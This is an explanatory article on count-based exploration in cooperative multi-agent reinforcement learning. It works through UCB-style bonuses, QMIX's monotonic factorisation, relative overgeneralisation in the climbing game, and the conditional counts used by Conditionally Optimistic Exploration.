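# Count-based exploration in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

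## What are visitation counts, and why would a team of learners use them?

Count-based exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program keeps a visitation count, written N, of how often it has met a situation or taken a given action there, and the learning algorithm adds a bonus where the count is low. For a single learner, the method is simple and supported by theorems. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners, called agents, work for one shared reward, and there is more than one option even for what to count.

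For example, *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) places two agents and a heavy box in a room of 15 × 15 cells. The box moves only when both agents push it in the same direction at the same time, and then by one cell. The agents earn 1000 points if they get it to the wall within 300 time steps, and nothing before that. When an agent pushes alone, neither it nor the box moves, and the reward is zero whether the push was pointless or only lacked a partner. All the baseline methods in the paper struggled to earn any reward on this task.

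Researchers call a reward like this sparse because it arrives only when the team completes the task or a rare step of it. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same room in a sparse version and a "dense" version, which gives up to six extra rewards as the box nears the wall. The dense version is easier because the agents get feedback along the way, but someone has to know the solution well enough to decide where to place the extra rewards.

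### The model and its terms

The global state is the full description of the environment at one moment. In the box room, it consists of the positions of the two agents and the box, and if each fills one cell, there are about 11 million possible arrangements. A joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take in one time step. With n agents and k actions each, there are k^n joint actions. A local observation is the part of the global state that one agent can see, which can be very small. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes a version of box pushing, credited to Seuken and Zilberstein, in which each agent receives only five zeros or ones that encode what is directly in front of it, so an agent facing an empty cell cannot tell where its partner is.

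The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that joint action a turns state s into state s′. The whole team receives one reward, R(s, a). Each agent also has a set of possible observations, with a rule for how likely each one is. The model also includes either a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. Because one observation is rarely enough to determine the state, an agent's policy maps its whole history of actions and observations to its next action. Only tiny cases can be solved exactly. An ordinary Markov decision process, with one decision maker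 that sees the state, takes polynomial time to solve, while the Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential.

Many of the learning methods in this field estimate action values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the program expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, corrects its estimate after every step by a fraction α of the error:

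Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. If all values start at zero, they stay at zero until a reward arrives. In the box room, Q-learning therefore learns nothing until the agents happen to push the box to the wall.

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the global state is available. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this by letting the agents share information while they learn. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. One common approach is value decomposition, which learns a value for the whole team as a combination of one value function per agent. The simplest version, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds the agents' values.

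QMIX is the standard example. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each agent has a network that turns its own history into a value Qᵢ for each of its actions. A mixing network takes the values of the chosen actions and outputs one team value, Q_tot. Training fits Q_tot to the shared reward. The mixing network may combine its inputs in a complicated, nonlinear way, under one constraint:

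∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX keeps the mixing weights non-negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. A separate network computes these weights from the global state. If each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ, the resulting joint action also has the highest Q_tot. For eight agents with three actions each, finding the best joint action means comparing 24 values instead of 6,561. After training, the mixing network and the global state are no longer needed.

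QMIX's constraint prevents it from representing some value functions, as the heavy box example shows. Suppose that pushing the box north and pushing it east are equally good, provided both agents push the same way. The first agent's better action is then whichever one its partner chooses. Under QMIX's constraint, the first agent's ranking of its actions cannot change with its partner's choice, so no setting of the weights reproduces these values. Amato says more generally that the factorisation should fail where an agent's choice depends on what others do in the same time step.

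### Why random trying fails

In both QMIX and VDN, agents usually gather experience with an epsilon-greedy rule. An agent takes a random action with probability epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

Eight agents with three actions each have 3^8 = 6,561 possible joint actions. If exactly one of these is useful and all agents choose uniformly at random, they need 6,561 tries on average to find it, and there is a 37% chance that they still haven't found it after that many. If the task needs two particular joint actions in a row, one attempt in about 43 million succeeds, and if it needs three in a row, one in about 282 billion does.

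Uniform choice is the favourable case. Practitioners tend to start epsilon near 1 and lower it, and once it is low the agents mostly repeat the actions that look best. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and the useful joint action requires all eight agents to switch from the actions they currently rate highest. Each agent then takes the right action with probability 0.1 / 3, or one in 30. Because the agents deviate independently, all eight do so together once in 656 billion steps on average, compared with once in 30 steps for a single learner with three actions and the same epsilon.

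*Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a real example of this arithmetic, again with boxes. Agents acting at random move a large box in a given time step with probability 4/9 × (1/9)^7, because the first agent must choose one of four pushes from nine actions and the seven others must choose the same push. That is about 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, or one success in roughly 11 million steps (the paper rounds this up to 10⁸). The experimenters therefore mixed 100 steps of expert demonstration into every 500 steps the agents collected themselves, which works only where an expert already exists.

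Even a single learner is unlikely to complete a long sequence of correct actions by choosing at random. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of River Swim, a chain of S states with the only reward at the far right end. The learner starts at the left and an episode lasts S − 1 steps, so it must go right at every step to reach the reward. Because all values are zero at first, the greedy choice is a tie, and epsilon-greedy in effect flips a coin at each step. The expected number of episodes before the first reward grows as 2^S. With 20 states, it is over half a million.

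Epsilon-greedy can work well on simple problems. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) tested it, with epsilon decreasing over time, on problems with a single state and two or ten actions (a "bandit", after the slot machine). It almost always performed best when well tuned, but its performance dropped quickly when it was poorly tuned. In a bandit, the result of each action is immediate. Epsilon-greedy has more trouble when a reward requires several right choices together, whether from several agents at once or from one agent over many steps, and a team moving a heavy box needs both.

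### Optimism, and the UCB rule

Instead of trying actions at random, a program can explore what it knows least about. Most provably efficient algorithms do this through optimism in the face of uncertainty. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) explain in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that such an algorithm treats each action in each state as if its value were as high as the data plausibly allow, then chooses the action with the highest value. Whether the algorithm gains from a good action or lowers its estimate of a bad one and moves on, its uncertainty shrinks.

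For a bandit, the best-known version is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. Auer and colleagues' rule UCB1 picks the action with the highest value of

x̄ + √( 2 ln t / N )

where x̄ is the average reward of the action so far, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and t is the total number of tries of all actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is the optimism bonus. Suppose that after 100 tries the record of two actions looks like this:

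| Action | Tries (N) | Average reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

A greedy rule would choose A. UCB1 chooses B because ten tries are too few to rule out that B is the better action. If both averages stayed the same, the rule would pick B 44 times in a row, until B's count had reached 54 and its bonus had fallen to 0.43. Then A would have the higher sum. The logarithm in the numerator keeps growing slowly, so the rule always returns to each action eventually.

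The square root in the UCB1 bonus comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. For an average of N rewards, the probability that the true mean lies more than a above it is at most e^(−2Na²). Substituting the UCB1 bonus for a gives a bound of t⁻⁴, so the inflated value very rarely falls below the true mean, and this becomes rarer over time.

UCB1 has a guarantee about regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Auer and colleagues prove that it tries an inferior action at most about 8 ln t / Δ² times in t tries, where Δ is the gap between that action's mean reward and the best one. For a gap of 0.1 and a million tries, the limit is about 11,000 inferior tries. Epsilon-greedy with two actions and epsilon fixed at 0.1 makes about 50,000 in every million, and that rate never falls.

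### Count bonuses for states and actions

A bandit has no states to travel through. With many states, a rarely tried action may lie ten steps away, and the learner has to be drawn towards it. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, solved this by putting the bonus inside the equation for the values:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √N(s, a)

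R̂ is the average reward the learner has seen for action a in state s. T̂ is the observed share of times that this action led to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. N(s, a) counts how often the learner has taken a in s, and the constant β sets the scale of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after the first visit, 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after a hundred. The middle term distinguishes the equation from UCB. Through it, a large bonus on one action raises the value of the state where that action is available, then the values of the states leading there, and so on back to the learner's current state. In River Swim, the bonuses on untried actions further to the right lead the learner to move right along the chain long before it has seen any reward.

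Many later algorithms don't use an explicit model of the environment and instead add β / √N to each reward received. The bonus is then an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the learning algorithm generates itself.

Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, their learner acts close to optimally in all but a limited number of steps, and that this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Polynomial growth is a great improvement on 2^S, but the bound can still be huge. It contains the square of the number of states, and for the 11 million arrangements of the box room that factor alone is above 10¹⁴. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the number of these steps scales than for predicting training time.

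A more modern form is UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, which Azar and colleagues introduced. It works in episodes of H steps. Before each episode the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, adds a bonus to the reward of every state and action, and computes the values backwards from the last step to the first, cutting off any value above H. It then follows the policy with the highest values for one episode and updates the counts. Belomestny and colleagues state the bonus as

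b(s, a) = 2H √( ln(SAHK / δ) / N(s, a) )

with S states, A actions and K episodes. N counts the visits at the same step of earlier episodes. The factor H is there because each reward is at most 1, so that a whole episode can be worth up to H, and a wrong estimate of where an action leads can cost something on that scale. The logarithm is the price of being right everywhere at once: the bound has to hold for every state, action, step and episode together, except with a small probability δ that the user chooses. Being a logarithm, it is a low price. Doubling the number of states adds 0.7 to it.

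The bonus is as large as the likely error in the estimated value of the next state, so with high probability the computed values are never below the true optimal ones. The regret in an episode is then at most the gap between the computed value and the policy's true value. That gap is a sum of bonuses and estimation errors, all of which shrink as 1/√N. Summing 1/√N over N visits gives at most 2√N, so total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and the average regret per episode goes to zero. The full bound is of order √(H³SAT), where T = HK is the total number of steps. Azar and colleagues also give a more elaborate bonus that uses the observed variance of the next state's value. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, its regret is of order √(HSAT) for large T, which matches the best any algorithm can achieve, up to logarithmic factors.

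Both theorems require the bonus to shrink at about the right rate. A constant bonus would keep distorting the values after the learner had nothing left to discover, and the learner would keep pursuing the bonus instead of the task. A bonus that fell much faster than 1/√N would drop below the error remaining in the estimates, and a few unlucky early results could then make the learner abandon a good action permanently. The error of an average falls as 1/√N, so that is the natural rate for the bonus.

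The UCBVI formula can produce very large bonuses. For 100 states, 9 actions, episodes of 10 steps, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it gives a bonus of 97 after one visit, 9.7 after 100 and 0.97 after 10,000, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 10. Bonuses of that size keep the learners exploring for a very long time, and in practice people usually tune the scale β. Amato warns that intrinsic rewards can bias learning and make a method perform worse than it would without them, and suggests trying a standard algorithm first.

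### From one learner to a team

The single-agent theory assumes that there is one decision maker, that it always knows its state, and that states recur often enough for their counts to grow. These assumptions fit a team poorly, because no agent controls the joint action or sees the whole global state, and a global state that includes every agent's position may rarely repeat.

One could restore the first assumption by treating the whole team as a single learner whose actions are the joint actions. The theorems then apply, but the team needs many more steps. Eight agents with three actions each turn A = 3 into A = 6,561, so by the bound the team needs about 2,187 times as many steps to reach the same average regret, before allowing for the larger number of states. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan and colleagues, 2017) points out that even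 for a single learner, the count stays at zero nearly everywhere in large problems. Later methods therefore use pseudo-counts, estimates that give credit for visits to similar states. In a team, the joint observations also shift as the agents' policies change, which destabilises novelty measures built for single agents, according to *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026).

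Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find no straightforward way to extend single-agent exploration to teams, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents and it is hard to tell which agent earned a shared reward. Their method draws on UCT, which applies UCB at every node of a search tree. It counts each agent's action given the choices of the agents before it. This is a middle ground between counting complete joint actions and keeping a separate count for each agent that ignores its teammates' actions, which takes the least computation.

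## What goes wrong when each agent counts only its own actions?

The simplest way to give a team an optimism bonus is to let each agent run UCB1 on its own, counting only its own actions. A very small game shows how this fails. Two agents with three actions each play the same one-step game repeatedly. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first agent takes action 1 and the second takes action 2, a pair written (1,2). The other eight pairs earn nothing.

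Until the team finds the reward, every action has an average of zero, so UCB1 picks the action that the agent has tried least. At the start all three are tied. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that algorithms typically break ties by taking the action with the smallest index. Under that convention, both agents cycle through actions 1, 2 and 3 in step, so the team plays (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) forever. After 300 rounds, each agent has taken each of its actions 100 times, but the team has never tried six of the nine pairs, including (1,2).

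The pattern would persist even if the payoffs changed. The agents share every reward, so if they follow the same deterministic rule and number their actions in the same way, their counts and averages stay identical and they always choose the action with the same number. Eight such agents with three actions each would only ever try three of their 6,561 joint actions. The symmetry between the agents causes the problem. If the second agent had four actions instead of three, the two cycles would have different lengths, and the agents would try all twelve pairs in twelve rounds.

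Breaking ties at random ends the lockstep but helps very little. Each agent still takes each action once in every block of three rounds, now in random order. In the round when the first agent takes action 1, the second takes action 2 with probability 1/3, so each block has a 1/3 chance of containing the winning pair. On average, two blocks (six rounds) fail before one succeeds, and the pair appears in the second round of the successful block. The agents therefore need 8 rounds on average, compared with 9 for two agents that choose uniformly at random without counting anything.

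Even this small gain becomes negligible as the team grows. By the same argument, n agents with k actions each need k^n − (k − 1)/2 rounds, compared with k^n for uniform choice. Eight agents with three actions each need 6,560 rounds instead of 6,561.

A joint count tracks each of the nine pairs separately, and the team plays whichever pair has the lowest count. The team therefore tries all nine pairs in nine rounds. If it picks untried pairs in random order, it finds the winning one after 5 rounds on average. The last column of the table shows how long each rule takes to try every pair if the agents keep choosing by count alone after finding the reward.

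| Rule | Average rounds to find (1,2) | Average rounds to try all nine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counts, ties by index | never | never |
| Separate counts, random ties | 8 | 21.2 |
| Uniform random choice | 9 | 25.5 |
| Joint count, random ties | 5 | 9 |

### Aiming at the same pair

The last column matters because a team that has found one reward can't know that it is the best one until it has tried the other pairs. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves a general result about this for games with two players and m possible pairs. If the agents share a goal, namely the pair that the team has tried least, they see all m pairs in m steps. If they choose uniformly and independently, they need on average

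m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

steps, where the sum in brackets is called the m-th harmonic number. For m = 9 that is about 25 steps.

With a shared goal, the agents try a new pair at every step, so they see all m pairs in m steps. Without a shared goal, suppose the agents have already seen i − 1 different pairs. They see a new pair on the next step with probability (m − i + 1)/m, so finding one takes m/(m − i + 1) steps on average. Summing this for i = 1 to m gives m/m + m/(m − 1) + … + m/1, which is the formula above. The last few pairs take most of the time. When only one of the nine is missing, the agents need another nine steps on average to find it.

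The advantage of a shared goal grows slowly, because the harmonic number grows like the logarithm of m. The proof uses only the number of joint actions, so it also holds for larger teams. Eight agents with three actions each need 6,561 steps with a shared goal and about 61,450 without one. The agents have to know the goal, which is easy in centralised training because the program that runs the simulator can read the joint table and send each agent its part of the goal.

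Zhao and colleagues tested separate counts on a game of this size. One of the 6,561 joint actions, chosen at random, pays 1 with probability 0.9. All others pay 1 with a lower probability, which the experimenters set to 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Agents that each kept both their own counts and their own average rewards were slow to identify the best joint action, and their results varied widely over 50 runs.

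The averages are probably part of the problem. While the seven teammates choose at random, an agent's right action completes the best joint action only once in 2,187 tries. In the 0.8 version, the right action therefore earns 0.80005 on average and a wrong one earns 0.8. An agent would have to take an action about 77 million times before the random error in its average was as small as that gap.

### When a good action looks bad

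In that game the right action still has the highest average, though only slightly. If failed attempts at coordination are penalised, the right action can have a much lower average than a mediocre one. Wei and Luke (2016) call this problem relative overgeneralisation in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. Agents settle on a worse joint action because each agent's part in it does better than its part in the best joint action when teammates act arbitrarily.

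The classic example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Its payoffs are below, along with the average payoff each agent would record for each action if its partner chose uniformly at random.

| | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 | Agent 2 takes 3 | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
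| Agent 1 takes 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Agent 1 takes 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best pair is (1,1), worth 11, but both agents record a clearly negative average for action 1. Action 3 looks best to both of them, although they earn only 5 when both choose it. The mistake sustains itself because each agent will prefer action 1 to action 3 only if the other already takes action 1 often. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between actions 2 and 3, agent 1 will rate action 1 above action 3 only once agent 2 takes action 1 more than 65% of the time.

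Claus and Boutilier ran Q-learning agents on this game. The agents chose actions with higher estimates more often, and this preference grew stronger over time. They started at (3,3). With agent 1 mostly taking action 3, agent 2 discovered that action 2 earned 6 instead of 5, and switched. Agent 1 then discovered that it could earn 7 by also taking action 2. They stopped improving at (2,2), because any change by one agent alone lowers the reward, to −30 in two of the four cases. Both agents have to switch at the same time to get from 7 to 11.

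Adding more randomness does not reliably fix the problem. Wei and Luke cite earlier work by Wiegand in which relative overgeneralisation led learners to poor solutions even when their choice of actions was highly random.

The outcome of separate counting can also depend on how the actions are numbered. With the numbering above, two agents that break ties by index play (1,1) in the first round and earn 11. *QSIM* (2026), which uses the climbing game to test whether algorithms escape inferior solutions, lists the same payoffs with one agent's actions in reverse order. The three pairs with matching numbers are then worth 0, 7 and 0, so agents that always choose matching numbers would never earn the 11.

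Joint counts alone do not prevent relative overgeneralisation. If a team tries all nine pairs of actions equally often but each agent still averages the rewards for each of its own actions, the agents end up with exactly the averages in the table. They also need to learn a value for each pair. Even that is not enough if the agents then choose separately. Claus and Boutilier gave agents a separate value for every joint action, but each agent weighted these values by how often its partner had taken each action so far, so the partner's mistakes again affected how the agent valued its own actions. These agents had much more information than the ones that ignored their partners, but did not do much better.

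Value decomposition has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained QMIX on a three-by-three game in which the pair (1,1) earns 8, the four pairs where only one agent takes action 1 earn −12, and the rest earn 0. QMIX estimated the value of the best pair at −7.76, close to −8, the average payoff of the five pairs that include action 1. Under QMIX's constraint, once action 1 has a lower value than the others for both agents, (1,1) can't have a higher team value than the four pairs where only one agent takes action 1, so the closest fit gives all five the same value.

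Zhang and colleagues trace part of the error to exploration. Training minimises the squared error over the joint actions in the data, so each joint action has a weight equal to how often the team tries it:

Σ π(a) [ Q_tot(a) − y(a) ]²

Here π(a) is the probability that the exploring team takes joint action a, and y(a) is the return that the network should predict. If the team rarely takes the best joint action, an error in its value barely affects the loss. Visiting all joint actions equally often would give (1,1) a weight of one ninth, which is still too little to outweigh its four bad neighbours. The paper's method therefore steers exploration towards actions with a high best-case return.

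A natural response is to rate each action by its best result instead of its average. In the climbing game, this would give agent 1 the values 11, 7 and 6 and agent 2 the values 11, 7 and 5, so both would choose their part of (1,1). Wei and Luke warn that noisy rewards mislead such a learner, because the highest reward it has seen may be luck. Their algorithm rates actions by their best results at first, while teammates are still choosing arbitrarily, and gradually shifts to averages.

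Best-case ratings also fail when several solutions are equally good. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents earn 10 if both take action 1 or both take action 3, and are penalized if one takes action 1 and the other action 3. Both actions have a best case of 10, so purely optimistic agents could not coordinate on one and did badly. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to match their choice, they reached one of the two best pairs every time.

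Giving each agent its own exploration bonus does not reliably solve the problem either. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-step game that pays its maximum of 8 if all agents take action 1. But action 1 has the lowest average value for each agent, at −56, compared with −30 and −26 for the other actions. Agents with a UCB-style bonus, based on the spread of their estimated returns rather than on counts, earned 8 in half the runs and 5 in the other half. Epsilon-greedy agents did worse and never earned 8.

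### The price of joint counts

A table of joint counts and joint values avoids both faults, but it has a drawback that is easy to miss in the formulas because the number of actions appears only inside the logarithm in the UCBVI bonus. In the earlier example with 100 states and 100,000 episodes of 10 steps, the bonus after one visit is 95 for one agent with three actions and 110 for eight agents with 6,561 joint actions. The simplest bonus that Azar and colleagues proposed uses the logarithm itself instead of its square root, but it still grows by only about a third.

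The problem is the number of cells. UCBVI in this form keeps a count for every state, joint action and step of the episode, which makes 3,000 cells for the single agent and over 6.5 million for the team. The 100,000 episodes contain a million steps, enough to visit each of the single agent's cells 333 times on average, but fewer than one visit for every six of the team's cells. The team's bonus of 110 would therefore hardly shrink anywhere during the run.

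A program can save memory by storing counts only for joint actions that have occurred, but Zhao and colleagues still name memory as a limitation of their method, which counts joint actions. Saving memory also doesn't make the counts more informative. While nearly all of them are zero, nearly all joint actions have the same bonus, so the team chooses almost at random. In the first 100 rounds of a game with 6,561 joint actions, random choice already tries about 99 different ones, so counting joint actions would add less than one more on average.

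If the reward has no structure, no exploration rule can avoid a long search. Suppose exactly one of m joint actions is rewarded, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each failure rules out one joint action but doesn't help the team choose among the rest. The best strategy is to never repeat a joint action, which takes (m + 1)/2 tries on average. That is 3,281 tries for eight agents with three actions each, and about 21.5 million with nine actions each. Joint counting matches this average, but it is only about twice as fast as random choice.

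The same limit holds for problems with many states. Belomestny and colleagues show that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order √(H²SAT). For a team, A is the number of joint actions. So if the rewards can take any form, even a team that sees the whole state needs roughly 2,187 times as many steps with eight agents as with one.

*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) calls this exponential growth the "curse of multiple agents". Methods that estimate a value for every joint action need exponentially many parameters. In one-step games, a team can avoid this growth by accepting a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. Each agent runs a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as the agent's best single action would have done against the same teammates.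 The team's average play then approaches such an equilibrium. The error shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, multiplied by a factor that is only polynomial in the number of agents and actions.

Such an equilibrium can leave a cooperating team with no reward. In the game that rewards only (1,2), always playing (3,3) is an equilibrium of this kind. The reward would still be zero if either agent changed its action alone, so neither has any regret. In the climbing game, (2,2) is also such an equilibrium, and it gives the team a reward of 7 instead of the maximum of 11.

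A team can find the best joint action with less work only if the problem has some structure. In the extreme case where only one agent's action affects the payoff, *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that two agents with ten actions each need at most 20 tries if they explore their actions separately, compared with up to 91 if they work through the pairs. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) keeps the work polynomial in the number of agents when the team's value splits into separate parts for each agent. Without such structure, conditional counts can still reduce the work of choosing what to try next, because the agents choose in turn and none of them has to search all k^n cells for the one with the lowest count.

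## How can agents that choose in turn count each other's actions?

Two agents that each count only their own actions can miss the only rewarded pair of actions. If the second agent has access to the first agent's choice, it can keep separate counts for each of those choices and identify pairs the team has never tried. Conditionally Optimistic Exploration (COE), by Zhao and colleagues, works this way. During training, the agents choose their actions one after another in a fixed order, and each takes account of the earlier choices. Once the last agent has chosen, they all act simultaneously, so the environment receives an ordinary joint action.

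When agents choose in turn, their choices in one time step form a path through a tree. The root is the global state. It has one child node for each action of the first agent, each of those nodes has one child for each action of the second agent, and so on. With two agents and three actions each, the tree has three nodes on its first level and nine leaves below them. Each leaf is a complete joint action. After the team acts, the environment moves to a new state, which is the root of the next tree.

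### UCT, the rule for trees

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), introduced UCT for programs that plan by simulating many episodes from the current state. UCT treats the choice at every node as a bandit problem of its own and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 2C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average total reward of earlier episodes in which the program took action a at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits in which the program took a. With C = 1/√2, the bonus is the same as in UCB1.

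The reward for an action near the root also depends on choices further down the tree, which change as the search learns, unlike in an ordinary bandit. In a team, the first agent's best action may look poor until the second agent finds the right reply. Kocsis and Szepesvári argue upwards from the bottom of the tree. The lowest nodes are ordinary bandits, so their choices settle, which steadies the averages one level higher, and so on up to the root.

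### Counting along the path

In COE, agent i picks the action a with the highest value of

Qᵢ(τᵢ, a) + c_act √( 2 ln N(s, a_<i) / N(s, a_<i, a) )

Qᵢ is agent i's own value function from QMIX, τᵢ is its history of observations and actions, and a_<i stands for the actions that the agents before it have just chosen. The count in the logarithm, N(s, a_<i), is the number of times the team has been in state s and the earlier agents have made these same choices. The count in the denominator also includes agent i's own action a. No agent chooses before the first one, so its count in the logarithm is N(s). The constant c_act sets the scale of the bonus.

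A program needs only one table, of joint counts, to work out all of these numbers. To get a conditional count, it adds up the joint counts over everything the later agents might have done:

N(s, a_<i, a) = Σ N(s, a_<i, a, a_>i)

where a_>i runs over all combinations of the later agents' actions. If the team has played (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,1) once each, the first agent's count for action 1 is 2, and its counts for actions 2 and 3 are 1 each.

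If eight agents have three actions each, the first agent's count for one action is a sum over up to 2,187 cells. A program can avoid repeating these sums by also storing a count at every node and adding one to the eight counts on the path after each round. This requires storing up to 9,840 counts per state instead of 6,561. The agents then compare three numbers each, or 24 in all, whereas a search for the least-tried joint action would compare 6,561.

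All counts start at zero, so the formula initially divides by zero. Kocsis and Szepesvári mention in a footnote that an implementation has to avoid this, but they don't say how. Zhao and colleagues' published algorithm also starts its counts at zero and gives no rule for this case. A common convention is to give untried actions an infinite bonus, so that each is tried once before any are compared. Another is to add 1 to the count, as *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) does.

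The two conventions can lead to very different behaviour, because the experimenters' tuned values of c_act were 0.01 or zero. Suppose a node has 99 visits, c_act is 0.01 and the code adds 1 to both counts. An untried action then has a bonus of 0.01 × √(2 ln 100), or about 0.03, and the agent will pass it over if another action's learned value is only slightly higher. With an infinite bonus, the agent would always try it. If the code adds 1 only to the denominator, all the bonuses are zero after a node's first visit, because ln 1 = 0, and the agent may repeat the action it has just taken.

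### The two-agent game again

In the game that rewards only (1,2), agents that keep separate counts and break ties by index never find the reward. The table shows what happens with conditional counts under the same tie-breaking rule, when agents choose untried actions first.

| Round | First agent's counts | First agent takes | Second agent's counts given that choice | Second agent takes | Reward |
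|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

In round four the first agent returns to action 1. The second agent has already responded to that choice with action 1, so it tries action 2 and the team finds the reward.

If both agents continue with UCT, using averages that also depend on the first agent's choice, they try (1,3), (2,2) and (3,2) next and return to (1,2) in round eight. If they chose by count alone, they would try all nine pairs in nine rounds, as they would with a joint count. In larger teams that choose by count alone, visits to each node rotate through its branches, so n agents with k actions each try all k^n joint actions before repeating one.

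### Three places for a bonus

The action rule affects only what the team does in its current state, so COE also puts bonuses into the target that QMIX learns from. The target for a time step is

y = r + c_rew / √N(s, a) + γ max Mix[ Qᵢ(τᵢ′, aᵢ′) + c_boot / √N(s′, a′_<i, aᵢ′) ]

Here a is the team's joint action, r is the reward, and a prime marks the next time step. Mix is the mixing network, which receives one such sum from each agent. The maximum is over the next joint action. Training moves Q_tot for the current step towards y. Using an estimate of the next state's value in this way is called bootstrapping.

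The reward bonus uses the count of the complete joint action, which is never zero because the team has already taken that action. Q-learning carries the bonus back to the states that lead to it, as in Strehl and Littman's equation. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward bonus can encourage a learner to return to a state but not to visit it for the first time. A bonus applied when the agents choose their actions can encourage that first visit.

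The bonus inside the maximum connects the two. It raises the value of reaching s′ if some action there is still rare or untried, so the team has a reason to return and try it. Zhao and colleagues give another reason to put bonuses into the target. The bonus in the action rule shrinks with every visit, while a neural network adjusts its values slowly, so optimism built into the values lasts longer.

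In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, which Zhao and colleagues cite, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) use the same three placements in a method for single learners. They note that a new neural network usually outputs values near zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so the learner starts out pessimistic about everything. Setting the initial outputs high doesn't solve this, because training on the actions the learner has tried also changes the outputs for those it hasn't.

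Suppose a state has two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1, and both values start at zero. A greedy learner that happens to pick the poor action raises its value above zero and repeats it forever. A reward bonus makes things worse, since it goes only to the action the learner has tried. Rashid and colleagues keep the network pessimistic and supply the optimism from outside:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

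The constant C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how quickly it fades. Suppose C = 1, M = 2, and the learner's estimate for the poor action equals its first reward, 0.1. That action is then worth 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The untried action is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the learner tries it next. Adding 1 to the count keeps the bonus finite at zero visits, whereas COE's formula gives no finite bonus there.

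Rashid and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of steps when M is at least 1. They also give small problems where regret can grow linearly with time if the learner lacks either optimistic action selection or the reward bonus. In a maze with one reward, a learner with only the reward bonus did not find the goal, but adding a bonus to action selection let it do so. Leaving out the bonus on the next state's value made the results less stable.

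COE's tuned settings give less support for using all three bonuses. Zhao and colleagues tested scales of 0, 0.01 and 0.05 for each bonus on one task from each of three benchmark families, and kept the best combination.

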